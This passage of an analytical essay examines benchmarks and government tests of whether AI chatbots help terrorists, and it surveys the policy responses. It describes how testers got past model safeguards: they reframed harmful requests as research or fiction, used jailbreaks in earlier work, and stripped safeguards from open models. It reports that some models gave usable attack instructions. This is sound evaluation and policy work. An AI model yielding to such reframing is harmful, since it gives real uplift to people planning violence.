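The organization's director, Adam Hadley, explained how it measured uplift in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). For each prompt, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded how much the model's answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, it also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer on these topics that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

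This is a far better measure than relevance, but it still only compares texts. It can't show whether a person with the better text would succeed in building anything. To test that, researchers would need to give people a practical task and compare those who had a chatbot with those who had only a search engine. For bombs, they could do this only with harmless substitutes.

Hadley argues that critics who say the information is online anyway imagine one decisive disclosure, whereas a chatbot may help someone through many small corrections and steady encouragement. This is plausible and fits the worry about companion chatbots. But the benchmark's first round can't support the argument, because every test was a single question and answer.

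The benchmark also used no jailbreaks, covered only English, and tested 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse. Hadley therefore calls every figure a lower bound. That is fair for what a persistent user could get out of these models, but less clearly true of the headline figure of one third, which depends on the mix of prompts and models. Models refused questions about explosives around 80 percent of the time, but questions about knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying guns only about a third of the time, so a test with more questions about explosives would have produced a higher average refusal rate.

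One result from 2023 did reappear in this more careful test. When Tech Against Terrorism kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Weimann's team had found a similar effect with fictional and hypothetical frames, but their selection of prompts made its size hard to trust. The newer result makes it much more likely that the effect is real. Some of it may be intended, since a company that wants to help genuine researchers has to answer some questions it would refuse from a self-declared terrorist, but a chatbot usually can't check who is asking.

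A larger round followed in October 2026. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. This standard is sensible, because one such answer could be enough, but a model could refuse hundreds of requests and still fail for answering one. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Both rounds included some open models with their safeguards removed, which makes the overall results look worse than they would for ordinary chatbots alone.

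The fall from 50 percent in 2023 to a third in 2026 does not show that safeguards have improved, because the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of answers that were relevant, while the 2026 figure is the share that went beyond a web search, which is a much stricter test. If Tech Against Terrorism had used Weimann's definition, its figure would probably have been higher than a third. The prompts and models also differed, and eight in nine of the 2023 responses involved a jailbreak. The figure of three in five is not comparable with either, because it counts models instead of answers.

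Refusal rates are the closest thing to a common measure between the 2023 and July 2026 results, but even they aren't comparable, because the 2023 prompts included some about first aid and a screening had removed some that the chatbots wouldn't answer. Without jailbreaks, 46 percent of responses in 2023 were refusals or non-answers, and in July 2026 the rate of full refusals was 57 percent. To measure a trend, researchers would have to put the same questions to each new generation of models and grade the answers the same way.

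## Weimann's recommendations to AI companies and governments

Weimann's advice appears in the conclusion of the chatbot study, in press accounts of "Generative AI and Terrorism" and in interviews. It is short and general. He names goals and partners but proposes no draft rules or budgets. Some of the advice follows from the chatbot test, and the rest depends on broader arguments about companies and governments.

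### Advice to companies

Weimann and colleagues wrote that companies should review even their most sophisticated protections. This follows directly from their test, in which about half the requests succeeded without a jailbreak. The test is less useful for deciding which answers to stop giving, because the team also counted harmless answers as successes.

Weimann and his colleagues also called for an industry-wide effort, because a user could choose the platform with the weakest safeguards. In their test, some platforms were much laxer than others, but they did not study whether extremists look for the laxer ones.

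Users now have many more models to choose from. In May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face, all free to download. Many are probably variants of one another, but an agreement among large companies would not bind the independent developers who publish them. The large companies' own safeguards can also fail. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

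Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Weimann's indirect prompts had exposed much the same weakness three years earlier.

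Weimann also wants companies to plan for abuse before they release a product. He told Ynet that companies and governments "can't afford to be reactive". The test covered only chatbots that were already public, so it provides no evidence about when companies should act. The argument for planning early is strongest for downloadable models, because a company can correct a chatbot on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

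### Advice to governments

The second study calls on governments to regulate. The Jewish Press lists three goals: a better understanding of generative AI and its risks, good practices that reduce the abuse of chatbots, and incentives backed by enforcement. Governments would pursue these goals with AI developers, international organizations, universities and security agencies. Weimann told Ynet that the incentives could include rewards for companies that build in safeguards.

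Weimann's case for regulation relies on the claim that profit-driven companies will not invest enough in safety. The chatbot test can't establish this, because it measured answers rather than spending. Perplexity's high success rate could reflect a small safety budget or a looser view of what counts as harmful. Profit can also push a company toward safety. ActiveFence, an online safety firm cited in the chatbot study, warns that weak safeguards can damage a company's reputation, drive away users and lead to regulation.

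A better argument for regulation is that if a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, most of the harm falls on victims who may never have used it. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than the public would want, even if it spends a lot. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason to regulate. This argument does not establish how large the shortfall is or which rules would correct it.

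### Using AI against terrorists

The second study also proposes two "offensive" measures in which governments would use AI, though neither follows from the chatbot test. Governments would continuously monitor online material to find terrorists and their supporters and disrupt their propaganda. They would also use software that combines historical data, social media records and intelligence to forecast attacks.

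Monitoring is the easier task, because the material already exists and removing a harmless post does less damage than investigating a harmless person. Isaac Ben-Israel, a security researcher whom Ynet interviewed alongside Weimann, argues that analysing content is too slow. He looks instead at how a message spreads, and takes a million views within five or ten seconds as a sign of bots. This method could work in any language, but it would miss a small group posting by hand.

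Prediction has a harder problem, which is that terrorists are very rare. Suppose one person in a million is an attacker, and a detector correctly flags 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These invented figures are generous, since any real detector would have few attackers to learn from. In a population of a million, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

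0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 999,999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The detector flags roughly 10,000 innocent people for each attacker. In a country of 60 million, the police would have about 600,000 innocent people to investigate in order to find 59 of the 60 attackers.

The result depends heavily on whom the police screen. The table applies the same detector to three groups of a million people.

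| Attackers in the group | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |

A detector that is useless on the general public could therefore help investigators rank people they already have good reason to suspect. For its alarms about the general public to be right half the time, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about one in a million. Forecasting where an active armed group will strike next is a different and probably easier task, because such groups attack often enough to leave a pattern.

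In a CSIS brief of July 2026, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian add an objection based on privacy and civil liberties. They do not oppose the technology, and they expect it to improve forecasts of when and where groups attack. But they warn that officials may defer to a score even when the evidence behind it is weak, and that a badly designed system could amplify discrimination. Governments may also demand less evidence against non-citizens entering a country than against citizens. They worry most that a surveillance system built to catch terrorists could later be used for political monitoring. They recommend independent audits of the companies' claims, and judicial review.

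The newspaper's summary of Weimann's study mentions no such limits, but the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism lists the ethics of using AI in counterterrorism among the topics of his podcast interview.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong threat

Glazzard and colleagues, who doubt that AI gives terrorists much new capability, argue that warnings like Weimann's can do harm. Money and officials' attention are limited, so whatever a government devotes to countering AI-enabled terrorism is unavailable for other counterterrorism work. They think hostile states and organized criminals using AI for cyberattacks may be a much bigger danger.

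Glazzard and colleagues also fear what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. As people repeat a fear, it seems more plausible, so more people repeat it, until governments feel they have to act. Glazzard and colleagues point to the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. While leaders warned about such weapons and later about cyberattacks, terrorists were using knives and vehicles. Weimann made a similar point in 2004, describing who gained from the fear of cyberterrorism. News reports that repeated his 50 percent success rate but left out the control group's 49 percent may have fed a smaller cascade.

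The reply that preparing early costs less than reacting late is true of some measures, but Weimann does not estimate the costs, and a government that prepares for ten threats may face only one. Early action is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the harm would otherwise occur. A review of safeguards before release easily meets this standard, and the company pays for most of it. Mass prediction probably does not, because false alarms would use up investigators' time whether or not the threat was real.

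The threat is also less speculative than it was in January 2024, given the plots and the Boko Haram interviews of 2025 and 2026. Even so, waiting for evidence is politically appealing. Participants in workshops described by GNET said that governments usually regulate a technology only after it has done harm, because intrusions on privacy or other rights are hard to justify before then.

### What governments have done

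The European Union has gone furthest toward enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU agreed on the law in December 2023, a month before Weimann's chatbot study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it. The study welcomed that agreement and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

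In the United States, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) is the measure closest to Weimann's subject. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years and publish the unclassified part of each assessment. This would serve Weimann's goal of understanding the risk, but the act places no duties on AI companies. Glazzard and colleagues, who want policy to follow evidence, might also find little to object to in it.

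The bill would require each assessment to analyse cases in which terrorists used AI for propaganda and recruitment, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not require assessments to cover AI's use in planning conventional attacks, where the most worrying evidence has appeared.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 19, 2025, and it went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day. On June 11, 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version of the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), which went to the same committee. US Congress records showed no further action on either bill by early September. Each will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

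Legislators still lacked much of the information the bill was meant to provide. In a March 2026 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO what was known about how AI had changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks, and how federal agencies worked with technology companies to limit extremists' use of it. The covert chatbot tests came from a separate request by Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate committee from January and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

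Other proposals would regulate the models themselves. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By early December, three major proposals were before Congress, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to Weimann's advice to consider abuse from the start. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though this might not cover a chatbot that did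 exactly what a terrorist asked.

### Terrorism's place in safety reviews

Companies have done some of what Weimann recommended. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reports that nearly all the leading AI companies or their parent firms belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. GIFCT (2025) describes a working group that has drawn up shared practices for preventing terrorists from exploiting AI. The forum also runs a database of hashes, short codes computed from known terrorist images and videos, which lets one platform recognize a file that another has already found. The database can't recognize a newly generated image because there is no earlier copy to match. Heath therefore wants companies to share signs of misuse as well, such as the jailbreaks people try.

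Heath mainly complains that safety reviews give terrorism less priority than other dangers. The risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and none treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as possible users of such weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is similar, so the regulator with the strongest powers has no specific instruction to look for terrorist use. Heath founded a company that turns safety test results into governance advice, so has a commercial interest in more testing, but anyone can check these claims against the published frameworks.

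The companies have good reason to prioritize biological weapons, which could kill far more people than a homemade bomb, but they risk neglecting ordinary violence. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models refused questions about explosives far more often than questions about knives or buying guns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported tests involving extremism for recent models, done outside their main frameworks. Heath found that neither company defined the term, so an outsider can't tell whether they tested for propaganda, for help with a knife attack, or for both.
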